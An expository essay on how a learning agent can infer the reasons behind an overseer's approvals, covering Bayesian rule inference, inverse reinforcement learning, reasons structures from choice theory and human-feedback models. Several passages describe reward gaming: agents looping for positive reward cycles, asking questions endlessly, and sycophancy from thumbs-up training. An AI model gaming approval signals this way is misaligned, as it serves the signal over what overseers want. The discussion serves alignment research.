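# What an agent can infer about the reasons behind approval and disapproval

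## Verdicts, reasons and the agent's problem

An agent that learns from approval changes what it does according to how someone judges it. The agent can be anything that chooses actions, such as a person in a new job, a robot or a program that writes text. The overseer is the person or system that judges it, and a verdict is a single judgement of approval or disapproval on an action or course of action. A verdict that comes as a single number, or as a yes or no with no reason attached, is an approval signal. There is usually a reason behind the signal, meaning the properties of the action that the verdict depends on and how the overseer weighs them. The agent sees only the verdict, but it needs something like the reason to do well on cases the overseer has not judged.

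The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT produce an approval signal of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used those clicks as an additional training signal for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a language model (a program that learns to write text from large amounts of it). OpenAI thought a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, but nobody can tell from the click alone whether the answer was false, rude or just too long.

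The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil is roughly no more than the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow, so the child would be hit many times before learning it. Turing concluded that teaching also needs other, "unemotional" channels.

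Three such channels matter most here.

A correction changes the agent's action into a better one. Many doctors now make corrections daily when they edit clinical notes drafted by software before signing them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) contrast these edits with coarse ratings of quality and split each edited note into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that trace back to a single intent of the clinician. A correction shows where the draft fell short, which a rating doesn't, but it can still mislead. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in a collection of 30,000 patient encounters contain at least one change that the software's inputs do not support, such as a lab result that only the doctor had seen.

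*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can get three kinds of feedback from one edit of a drafted email. The edited text serves as a model answer. The two versions together also give a preference, since the user evidently likes the new one better than the old, even if they fixed only part of what was wrong. The amount of editing gives a penalty, which is zero when the user leaves the draft alone.

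In a demonstration, the overseer performs the task. For example, an experienced driver parks a car while a computer records the signals to the steering wheel and the brake. Steinhardt and Evans use a similar case in an essay on learning human values from behaviour.

An explanation is feedback in words about what was good or bad in an action, or why. A manager gives one by writing "too long, and where does this figure come from?" beside a draft. Some training methods now use comments like that directly. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a model first learns to write the kind of response that would draw a given comment, then practises writing responses that fit a favourable one.

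### Four rules for one record

Suppose an assistant drafts replies to customers' questions, and an overseer reads each draft and presses "approve" or "reject". The assistant has a stock of ready-made answers, all short and with a link to a source. When none of them suits the question, it writes its own reply, which is long and has no source. After twenty drafts, the overseer has approved twelve, all short and sourced, and rejected eight, all long and unsourced.

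At least four rules fit all the feedback in this record so far, which makes each a candidate reason. The overseer may approve a reply if it is short, if it has a source, only if it meets both conditions, or if it meets either one.

| Candidate rule | Short, sourced | Short, no source | Long, sourced | Long, no source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | approve | approve | reject | reject |
| Sourced | approve | reject | approve | reject |
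| Both | approve | reject | reject | reject |
| Either | approve | approve | approve | reject |

All twenty drafts fall in the two outer columns, where the four rules agree. The rules differ only in the two middle columns, and the assistant has never sent a reply that falls in either.

It is tempting to think that more data would help. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, lets the assistant check. The formula goes back to a posthumous essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*. The assistant starts by giving each candidate a probability, its prior. After the verdicts it computes a revised probability, the posterior:

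$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{verdicts}) = \frac{P(\text{verdicts} \mid \text{rule}) \times P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{verdicts})}$$

The first term in the numerator is the likelihood, which is how probable the verdicts would be if the overseer used that rule. The denominator is the same for every rule and makes the posteriors add up to one.

Let the four priors be 1/4 each, and suppose the overseer never slips. Another thousand drafts go out, all of the same two kinds as before, and the overseer approves the short sourced ones and rejects the rest. Under the *short* rule those thousand verdicts were certain, so their likelihood is 1. It is also 1 under *sourced*, *both* and *either*. The posterior of each rule is therefore

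$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac14}{1 \times \tfrac14 + 1 \times \tfrac14 + 1 \times \tfrac14 + 1 \times \tfrac14} = \tfrac14,$$

exactly where it started. Uneven priors would not change the outcome. An assistant that began with 40% on *short* and 10% on *either* would finish with 40% and 10%, and whatever preference it had between the two would still come entirely from its prior.

A careless overseer makes no difference either, within limits. Say the overseer presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The likelihood of a thousand verdicts that all agree with the rule is then 0.95 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 5 in 10<sup>23</sup>. That is a tiny number, but it is the same tiny number under all four rules and it cancels. (It would not cancel if slips were more common under one rule than another, say because checking for two things at once is harder than checking for one.)

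The assistant did learn something from the first verdicts, and the amount can be measured in bits, the usual unit of information. A yes-or-no answer provides one bit when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Picking one possibility out of four equally likely ones takes two bits, and picking one out of sixteen takes four. There are sixteen possible rules that depend only on whether a reply is short and whether it is sourced, because there are four kinds of reply and each could be approved or rejected. If the assistant starts with all sixteen equally likely, its first approval of a short, sourced reply rules out eight, and its first rejection of a long, unsourced one rules out four more. Those two verdicts gave it two bits. The other eighteen and the thousand after them gave it none, because the four remaining rules all predicted the same results. Turing's ceiling would have allowed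 up to 1,020 bits from these 1,020 verdicts.

A verdict on a short reply with no source would give the agent another bit of information. Approval would leave *short* and *either* as possible reasons, and rejection would leave *sourced* and *both*.

The assistant's task is easier in this example than it would be in real life, because the assistant has only two properties to consider and knows what they are. In a real case, the overseer might care about tone, and the ready-made answers might happen to be polite. The number of rules that fit the same record grows very quickly with each extra property.

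### Rewards, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

Each draft so far has been a separate case. Many tasks take several steps, with a verdict only at the end or occasionally along the way, and research on these tasks has its own vocabulary.

A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of situations and actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent could take, and researchers commonly use one as a stand-in for what the overseer wants. The *short* rule becomes a reward function if sending a short reply earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Unlike a verdict, which concerns only something the agent did, a reward function also covers steps the agent has never taken.

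The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. This is discounting. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at the initial step, $r_1$ the reward at the next, and so on.

Suppose a customer's question is unclear, and approval of the final reply is worth 1. If the assistant guesses what the customer meant and answers at once, it has a 60% chance of approval, for an expected return of 0.6. If it asks a clarifying question first, it earns nothing on that step but has a 95% chance of approval on the next. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the expected return from asking is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, so asking is better. With γ at 0.5, that return falls to about 0.48, so guessing is better. In practice, users of the chat system in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026)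 often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying response and reacted only to the concrete answer that followed.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to search for a policy with a high expected return. In OpenAI's account of how it trains language models, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them according to a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The agent doesn't have to settle on a reason for the ratings. An assistant could learn to send short, sourced replies and win approval every time without settling on any of the four rules.

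Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to the reward function the behaviour serves. Stuart Russell first posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and two years later he and Andrew Ng derived three methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The one being watched need not be a teacher. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse, and a marketer who watches shoppers on a website to work out how much they value an offer.

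In its Bayesian form, the calculation is the one the assistant did above, with reward functions in place of rules. The learner puts a prior on reward functions, works out how someone pursuing each one would act, and compares this with what the person did. In the parking example, a reward function that counts only speed makes a slow, careful approach to the kerb improbable, so the learner lowers the probability of that reward function after seeing such an approach. Other reward functions will explain the same parking equally well, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that some of this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data.

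All of this depends on a feedback model, an assumption about how the overseer's reason produces the feedback that the agent sees. In the example of the drafts the model was very simple: the overseer applies the rule and presses the matching button. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a more general one that covers corrections, demonstrations and comments along with plain reward and punishment. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, some of them never spelled out. The driver who parks the car one way could have parked it in many others. The person tends to choose options with higher reward, though not without fail:

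$$P(\text{choice } c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of what option $c$ stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

Verbal feedback requires an extra step. The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, so the robot has to translate it into the trajectories it describes before comparing their rewards with those of the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the need to know the options is a weak point of the whole approach. If the robot is wrong about what else the person could have done, it will draw the wrong lesson from what the person did.

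### The order of the task

For the assistant with its four rules, the work falls into six steps, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Settle what would count as having the reason. It might need the overseer's exact rule, or just enough to get the next hundred drafts right.
2. Decide what a press of "approve" means. The overseer could mean that the draft is good, or only that it is better than the last few.
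3. Find out which candidate reasons the verdicts leave open.
4. Look for feedback that would separate them, perhaps by sending a long reply with a source, or by asking the overseer to comment.
5. Check whether it has already adopted a wrong reason, one that fits the feedback and is not the overseer's.
6. Act sensibly on whatever doubt remains. When a question allows a reply that is both short and sourced, the assistant can send that one, because the overseer would approve it under any of the four rules.

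## What would count as recovering the reason

Predicting an overseer's verdicts on familiar cases is the easiest of three targets an agent could aim at, and it may not require knowing the overseer's reason. An assistant might only have to deal with the next hundred customers. If their questions stay much the same, so will its drafts, and it already knows which kind the overseer approves. Predicting verdicts is enough for a job like holding back drafts that would waste the overseer's time.

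Predicting verdicts on new cases is harder. The assistant has to do this as soon as it learns to add a source to its long replies, because the four rules disagree about long replies with sources. Any agent that comes up with options the overseer has never seen has to do the same.

The hardest target is to know the reasons behind the verdicts. Even if the assistant could predict the verdict on every possible reply to today's customers, it might not know whether the overseer wants sources because customers can check them or because company policy requires them. It would need to know that to explain a rejection to a new colleague, or to work out which replies would become acceptable if the policy changed.

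### Verdicts and the structure behind them

Notation from choice theory, the formal study of how people choose among options, makes these targets exact. Dietrich and List (2017) use it in *What Matters and How it Matters* to describe moral theories, but their definitions apply to any judge who sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable.

They start with a set of possible options. A context, $K$, is a situation in which someone has to choose, and $[K]$ is the set of options available there. A rightness function, $R$, picks out the permissible options in each context, so $R(K)$ is a subset of $[K]$ and can contain one option, several or none. For the assistant, the options are drafts, a context is a customer's question together with the drafts that could answer it, and $R(K)$ contains the drafts the overseer would approve. $R$ includes every verdict the overseer would give, even on drafts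 nobody will ever write, but not the reasons for them.

Dietrich and List describe reasons in terms of properties, which can depend on the option, the context or both. In a restaurant, *vegetarian* is a property of the meal alone, and *offering two or more options* is a property of the menu. *Most calorific* is relational, because the same meal can be the most calorific on one menu and not on another.

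A reasons structure then has two parts:

- a function $N$ that gives the set of properties that matter in each context, $N(K)$;
- a weighing relation, written $\trianglerighteq$, that compares sets of properties. $S \trianglerighteq S'$ means that the set $S$ outweighs the set $S'$ or ties with it.

To get from the structure to a verdict, take each available option $x$ and ignore all its properties except those that matter in this context. Call what remains $N(x,K)$. The option is permissible if this set outweighs, or ties with, the corresponding set for every available option:

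$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for all } y \in [K]\}$$

The assistant's four candidate rules look like this:

| Rule | Properties that matter | Sets that outweigh or tie with every set |
|---|---|---|
| Short | short | {short} |
| Sourced | sourced | {sourced} |
| Both | short, sourced | {short, sourced} |
| Either | short, sourced | {short}, {sourced}, {short, sourced} |

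A set missing from the last column does not outweigh any set or even tie with itself. This allows the overseer to reject the only draft on offer. If that draft is long and unsourced, its set of relevant properties is empty, and because the empty set does not tie with itself, nothing is permissible. Dietrich and List use the same device for a moral theory that forbids every violation of rights, even when all the available options violate some.

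*Short* and *sourced* differ in which properties matter, while *both* and *either* differ only in how the same properties are weighed. An agent can therefore identify exactly the right properties and still have the wrong reason.

Weighing can be more complicated than a table like this suggests. The simplest method gives each property a fixed positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. Dietrich and List quote the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who thinks reasons often don't work that way: an act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour when the point is to protest against the law. Citing a source could work similarly. It helps in a reply about refunds but might seem cold in a reply to someone closing a dead parent's account. An assistant that learned a single weight for "sourced" would get one of those replies wrong.

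In this notation, the agent's easiest goal is to match $R$ in the contexts it already knows, and a harder one is to match $R$ in all contexts. Knowing what the verdicts are based on means finding $N$ and $\trianglerighteq$.

### Why a ranking of options may not exist

It would be simpler to skip the properties and look for a ranking of the options, with the permissible ones at the top. Dietrich and List show why this can fail with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest at a dinner party may choose from a large, a medium and a small piece of cake. It is greedy to take the largest, so the guest may take either of the others. If the large piece has already gone, the medium one is now the largest, and the polite guest has to take the small one:

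$$R(\{\text{large}, \text{medium}, \text{small}\}) = \{\text{medium}, \text{small}\}$$

$$R(\{\text{medium}, \text{small}\}) = \{\text{small}\}$$

No fixed ranking of the pieces, or score that gives each piece one number, can produce these verdicts. The medium piece was acceptable when the small one was also available, so it would have to rank at least as high as the small one. But when only those two are left, the medium piece is unacceptable, so it would have to rank lower.

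A reasons structure can account for this with one relational property, *polite*, which a piece has when it is not the largest on offer, and a weighing relation that ranks {polite} above the empty set. An agent that had won approval ten times for taking the medium piece from three could easily miss the property and conclude that medium pieces are fine.

Describing the options more fully can rescue the ranking, because "the medium piece when a larger one is there" and "the medium piece when it is the largest" can then have different ranks. Dietrich and List show that this always works if each description includes the entire context, since no option then occurs in more than one context and the permissible ones can go at the top. But the ranking then only restates the verdicts, and it is useless to a learner because the options in the next case will always be new.

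Relational properties can also explain verdicts that look like mistakes. Dietrich and List discuss a case in the style of the philosopher Larry Temkin, with three options: curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion people from a very slight one. They give these total welfare values of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. Someone might choose the 10,000 people over the one, the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. These choices form a cycle, which an observer could attribute to carelessness.

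Dietrich and List instead add a property they call disrespect. An option is disrespectful if someone would lose far more from it than anyone would lose from an available alternative. Saving the billions is disrespectful only when the alternative is to cure the dying person. If the weighing relation ranks every option that isn't disrespectful above every option that is, and otherwise ranks by welfare, all three choices follow from one consistent ordering. An agent that assumed a fixed ranking of the options would have treated at least one of the choices as a mistake.

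### "It scored higher"

Even when there is a ranking of options, it may not contain a reason. Dietrich and List point out that if someone asks why one option is permissible and another is not, answering "because it is better" only raises the question of what makes it better.

Whether a reward function reveals the overseer's reason also depends on the form it takes. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited data cannot always single out one reward function, but an agent that did identify the right one might still not know the reason. If the function is a formula that awards one point for a short reply, anyone can read the reason from it. If it is a large neural network that gives one draft 0.91 and another 0.34, the agent can know every number it will ever produce and still have to find out whether length or the source made the difference.

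Moral philosophy has a close parallel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes how to turn almost any moral theory into one that requires people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. The outcome of every act the original theory permits is ranked above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives, so the new theory gives the same verdicts. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, observes that someone could use the new theory to find out what the old one requires but not, in any straightforward way, why. A reward function fitted to an overseer's approvals is built similarly, by ranking approved drafts above rejected ones.

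The philosopher Paul Hurley calls a ranking copied from existing verdicts an "explanatory fifth wheel". Baumann (2025), in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, thinks this objection proves less than it seems to, because someone else might have arrived at the same ranking independently and for good reasons. This seems right, and some overseers do go by a score. If a supervisor approves whichever draft the customer-satisfaction software rates highest, "it scored higher" is the reason, though the rating will itself depend on other properties of the draft.

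### Different reasons for the same verdicts

Unlike the assistant's four rules, some reasons differ from each other yet lead to the same verdict in every case. Dietrich and List's example is ethical egoism, the view that each person should do whatever is best for that person. On one version, what matters changes with the chooser, so Anna's welfare matters when Anna is choosing and Ben's matters when Ben is. On another, what matters is always the same thing, the chooser's own welfare. Both versions give the same verdict in every possible context.

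Dietrich and List show that this is quite general. If any reasons structure yields a given set of verdicts, then so does one in which the same properties matter in every context, although some of those properties may have to depend on the context. Suppose the overseer cares only about length when a customer writes from a phone, and only about sources when the customer writes from a computer. An assistant could get the same verdicts from a single property, *suits the device*, that matters every time.

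The choice gets much wider if any property may count. Suppose an overseer decides on each draft by tossing a coin. We can still assign each draft the property of being exactly that draft in answer to exactly that question, and let the property of an approved draft outweigh those of its rivals. This fits every toss of the coin. Dietrich and List use this construction to show that any set of verdicts, however arbitrary, can be represented this way. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence of a reason until someone has specified which properties may count.

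Verdicts can help a little with that decision. If the overseer approves one short, sourced reply and rejects another, and neither verdict was a mistake, then length and sources can't be all that matters, and the list of properties needs to grow. But no verdict can show that the list is too long, because a longer list will fit anything that a shorter one fits, so the limit has to come from outside the data. Dietrich and List suggest that admissible properties might be the ones that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. An agent would have to work out which properties those are from what it already knows about people.

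Even a sensible list of properties leaves room for error. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea, where the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. Cup colour is an ordinary property and predicts the choice every time, but the person doesn't care about it. In this case, swapping the cups would show whether colour matters. Schwarz's more serious objection is that Dietrich and List never explain what makes a property matter. If a property matters because it is a reason for the person's preference, then the formalism takes the idea of a reason for granted and cannot also define it. This is a fair objection to the formalism as a theory of reasons, but it matters less here, where the formalism is used to state what the agent would have to find out.

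### Whether it matters if every verdict agrees

Some philosophers doubt that there is anything left to find out once two theories agree on every verdict. Jamie Dreier compares such theories to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where saying that water boils at 100°C describes the same fact as saying that it boils at 212°F. Schroeder reports another of Dreier's examples, in which one person calls equality a good feature of an outcome, and another follows the philosopher John Rawls in saying that equality isn't good in itself but helps to make an act right. If equality plays exactly the same part in both people's decisions, Dreier thinks they disagree only about a label.

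Douglas Portmore had taken the opposite side. In his view, a moral theory should identify what makes acts right, so two people can approve of exactly the same acts and still hold different theories.

Schroeder finds Dreier's view plausible for equality but not in general, and uses a theory from Robert Nozick to show why. On this theory, people should produce as much happiness as they can, but may never sacrifice one human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas the ban only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. A manager might similarly want replies to be as helpful as possible, provided they never reveal another customer's address. One could copy the manager's verdicts with a single score for helpfulness and an infinite penalty for revealing an address, but it is hard to believe the manager thinks of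 a leaked address as infinitely unhelpful.

Dietrich and List compare the dispute to an old one about science, where two theories can predict all the same observations but explain them differently. Instrumentalists, who regard theories as tools for handling observations, think the choice between two such theories matters little. Realists think at most one of the explanations is true. Dreier's position resembles the instrumentalists', and Dietrich and List think anyone who cares about reasons should side with the realists.

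An agent doesn't have to settle this, because it is hardly ever in the situation the philosophers describe. They stipulate that two theories agree on every possible case, but the agent has seen only some verdicts, and theories that agree on those may disagree on others. Baumann gives the example of a president who could prevent a series of attacks by having a captured terrorist tortured. Some philosophers say that the president should do it because it has the best consequences, and so would not be acting wrongly. Others say that the president should do it but would still be acting wrongly. They agree about what the president should do, but they may well disagree about whether the president would owe anyone an apology.

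Unlike a scientist, an agent may have to act on one of two theories that no observation could tell apart. Baumann describes the philosopher André Kukla's method for producing a rival to any scientific theory, which is to claim that the theory holds while somebody is looking and that other laws apply the rest of the time. Most people would call the addition idle, since nobody could ever observe its effects. In the assistant's case, the rival theory is that the overseer wants short replies among the drafts they read and long ones among the drafts they don't. No verdict could count against this. But if the overseer reads only a sample, the assistant still has to send the other replies, and it needs grounds other than verdicts for keeping those short.

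### Immediate and deeper reasons

Another of Schwarz's examples bears on how far the agent should look. A man carries an umbrella because it is raining. He wants to stay dry, and has no particular fondness for rain or umbrellas. The rain is a reason because it means the umbrella will keep him dry, and it would stop being one if he could walk the whole way under cover. Schwarz concludes that "reason" covers both what a person ultimately cares about and any fact suggesting that an action will promote it. He argues that Dietrich and List's model fits only the first.

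Return to the overseer, and suppose that the *sourced* rule is correct. The immediate reason for an approval is that the reply has a source. The deeper reason might be that customers can then check the answer, or that company policy requires a source. As long as every source is one that customers can open, and the policy stays in force, the assistant has no need to know which it is. These are some cases where it would:

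| Reply | Overseer wants customers to be able to check | Overseer is following the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Has a link that the customer can open | approve | approve |
| Has a link that the customer can't open | reject | approve |
| Has no source, but sets out a calculation the customer can redo | approve | reject |
| Has no source and no way to check it, after the company drops the policy | reject | approve |

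Cases like these may be rare for a long time. If 2% of links lead to pages that customers can't open, the two deeper reasons lead to the same verdict on 98% of sourced replies, and an assistant that had picked the wrong one could look almost perfect. If the company then moves its help pages behind a staff login, so no customer can open them, agreement on replies with those links drops from 98% to zero, even though nothing about the overseer has changed.

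The last row of the table differs from the others because the rule itself changes. When the company drops the policy, an overseer who was following it will stop asking for sources, while one who wants checkable answers will keep asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more dramatic example. Two people agree that the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain. One believes this because God is good and wills it, and the other because only outcomes matter. They will give the same verdicts as long as their beliefs don't change. If the believer became convinced that God wills cruelty, that person would have to accept that cruelty is right, while the other's view of cruelty wouldn't change.

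Deeper reasons usually have further reasons behind them. The overseer may want checkable answers so that customers trust the company, and want their trust so that they renew their contracts. The overseer may not be able to say where this ends, since people do not always know their own reasons. The assistant only has to trace the reasons far enough to handle the changes it is likely to meet. If the help pages might move, it should find out whether the overseer's aim is to make answers checkable. It probably doesn't need to consider contract renewals until someone asks it to write to a customer who has already cancelled.

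## What an approval signal means

Suppose the assistant sends a short reply with no source, and the overseer presses "approve". If approval means that the reply is acceptable as it stands, only *short* and *either* remain, at 50% each. But approval may mean only that the assistant is getting closer. Every earlier reply the assistant wrote itself was long and unsourced, so an overseer who wants both properties might well approve the first short one. In that case, the approval rules out only *sourced*, and the other three rules remain, at a third each.

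The assistant can't put off this question until it has more verdicts, because Bayes' rule needs likelihoods and only a feedback model can supply them. It can divide its probability among several feedback models, but someone has to choose which models to include. If it gives "acceptable" and "getting closer" a 50% chance each, approval has a probability of 1 under *short* and *either*, ½ under *both* and 0 under *sourced*, so the posteriors are 40%, 40%, 20% and 0.

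### Four readings of "good"

The differences are easier to see in a task with more than one step. In the earlier example of the customer's unclear question, suppose a solved problem is worth 1. Guessing is then worth 0.6, and asking first is worth 0.855 at a discount factor of 0.9. Now the assistant can also look up the customer's recent orders and answer at once, with a 95% chance of success.

The table shows what an overseer who cares only about solving the problem would say about each action, on average, under different feedback models.

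| What the feedback reports | Guess | Ask | Look up orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0.6 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Whether the action was correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long-run worth | 0.6 | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| Improvement, for an assistant that always guesses | 0 | 0.255 | 0.35 |
| Improvement, for an assistant that always looks up orders | −0.35 | −0.095 | 0 |

Now the assistant asks the customer a clarifying question, and the overseer says "good".

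If feedback is a reward to be maximised, it has the same role as the reward function in ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$f(s,a) = R(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $f$ the feedback. Saying "good" when an assistant asks a question then means that asking is valuable in itself, whatever follows. If the assistant receives a reward of 1 for each question and 1 for a final answer that ends the conversation, with rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, it gets a total of 1.9 by asking once and then answering, but 10 by asking questions forever.

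A sign that the action was correct works differently. The overseer has a target policy in mind, written $\pi^*$, and checks the action against it:

$$f(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a = \pi^*(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The "good" now means that the overseer would have asked too. If the target policy has only one correct action for each situation, the "good" also means that looking up the orders was wrong, which is surprising if the overseer only wants a quick solution. Perhaps the overseer has a reason the assistant hasn't thought of, such as the customer's privacy.

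TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", uses a third model. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it. The agent should therefore learn to predict the trainer's feedback and take the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

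where $\hat H$ is the agent's estimate of the feedback. It doesn't add up future feedback, because that would count the future twice. In their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe this feedback as roughly $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the policy the trainer wants. A "good" for asking means that asking leads somewhere good. Looking up the orders might be better still, and the assistant won't know until it tries.

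The last model is the one behind COACH, or "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treat feedback as an estimate of the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ now and following the agent's current policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following that policy throughout. A "good" means only that asking was better than what the assistant usually does. If the assistant usually guesses, asking is an improvement of 0.255. If it guesses only half the time and otherwise asks, the improvement falls to about 0.13, and if it always asks, the improvement is zero. An assistant that has learned to look up orders would get a "bad" for asking the same question.

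An agent that wants only to behave well can sometimes avoid choosing among these models. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, modified COACH to discount later feedback and proved that the new version converges whether the trainer reports immediate rewards, correct actions or advantages. The original ignores the discount factor, so it can choose a large distant reward when the trainer would rather have a smaller one now. But an agent that wants to know why the overseer approved still has to choose a model. For example, "good" is evidence that the overseer likes questions if it reports an immediate reward, but hardly any evidence of that if it reports an advantage.

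### Teaching a dog to walk home

Psychologists have tested whether people mean their feedback as an incentive or as a sign. For a single action, such as pressing a lever once, a treat looks the same either way. Ho, Cushman and colleagues therefore used a task with several steps, in which the two purposes call for different feedback (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019).

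A virtual dog lives on a grid of nine tiles. It starts in the bottom left corner, and the house is in the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden, which the dog must stay out of. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

Ho and colleagues described two kinds of dog that might be learning this. The first treats feedback as a reward and values each action by the feedback it brings now plus the most it can expect later:

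$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_{\pi} E_{\pi}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

The second treats feedback as evidence about the teacher's target policy. It uses Bayes' rule as the assistant did, with policies in place of rules:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

where $h_t$ is everything the dog has done and been told so far. At each tile it takes the action most likely to be correct, given those beliefs.

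A teacher who gives a biscuit for each step towards the house teaches the second dog well, but the first dog finds a loophole. Suppose a correct step earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight home earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4, and then the lesson is over. Walking forwards and backwards along the path for ever earns 1 on every other step, which comes to about 5.3. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the agent back to where it started with a profit:

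$$f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \dots + \gamma^n f_n > 0$$

Shah and colleagues show that an agent that adds up correctness signals will learn exactly the target policy, because it loses a point for every wrong step. Their sum continues forever, so an agent following the correct policy can always collect more points. The result may not hold for a task that ends, such as a dog walking to its house, because the dog can't collect any more points once it arrives.

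Teachers who meant their feedback as an incentive would have to close the loophole, either by rewarding only arrival at the house or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the biscuits. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online judged every possible step on the grid, each taken by a different dog. Their slider ran from a mild electric shock (coded −1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (coded +1).

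Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback containing at least one positive reward cycle. On the numerical scale, a walk up the path, down through the garden and back to the start earned an average net reward of 1.20. The finding doesn't depend on treating a biscuit as exactly twice as good as praise, because Ho and colleagues also asked what the dog would prefer. For example, 25 participants thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two praises than nothing.

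Cycles appeared about as often in physical feedback as in spoken feedback, even though praise might seem more likely than shocks to invite communication. Among 80 more people, cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 who used a scale of purely physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of the 40 who used a purely spoken one.

The teachers might also have planned to stop rewarding the dog once it had learned. In a second set of experiments, one dog improved over several days on a schedule fixed in advance. People gave smaller rewards as it improved, but they didn't stop. After two perfect days, the average reward for the loop through the garden was still 0.67. After seven, it was 0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so this part of the evidence is weaker than the rest. But teachers who meant to remove the incentive could have done so much sooner.

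In the final set, 540 people trained programs that really learned from them, some by maximising reward and some by inferring the target policy. The programs that inferred the policy learned the whole task. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path but often failed to go into the house, and their teachers didn't respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps. Programs that were better at maximising reward tended to do worse at the task. The pattern was the same when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

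These were virtual learners on one small grid, and everyone knew it. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people give rewards for an agent to maximise. An earlier paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013), points the same way. It found that people's feedback is generally positive, which causes problems for agents that try to accumulate it.

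A designer can use the cycle test to check whether an overseer's verdicts are rewards in this sense. The designer records the verdicts on individual steps, computes the behaviour that would collect the most approval, and runs it in a simulator. If the agent goes round in circles, or the assistant never stops asking questions, the verdicts weren't rewards.

### Correct actions and permissible places

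An agent can know that feedback is a message without knowing what it means. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 teachers by their patterns of feedback and found two large groups, with the remaining eight people in several small ones.

The 15 teachers in one group rewarded steps on the best route and punished other steps, as the correctness model predicts. The 16 in the other group rewarded the dog for being on the path and punished it for being in the garden, whichever way it was walking. Neither learner model had predicted this.

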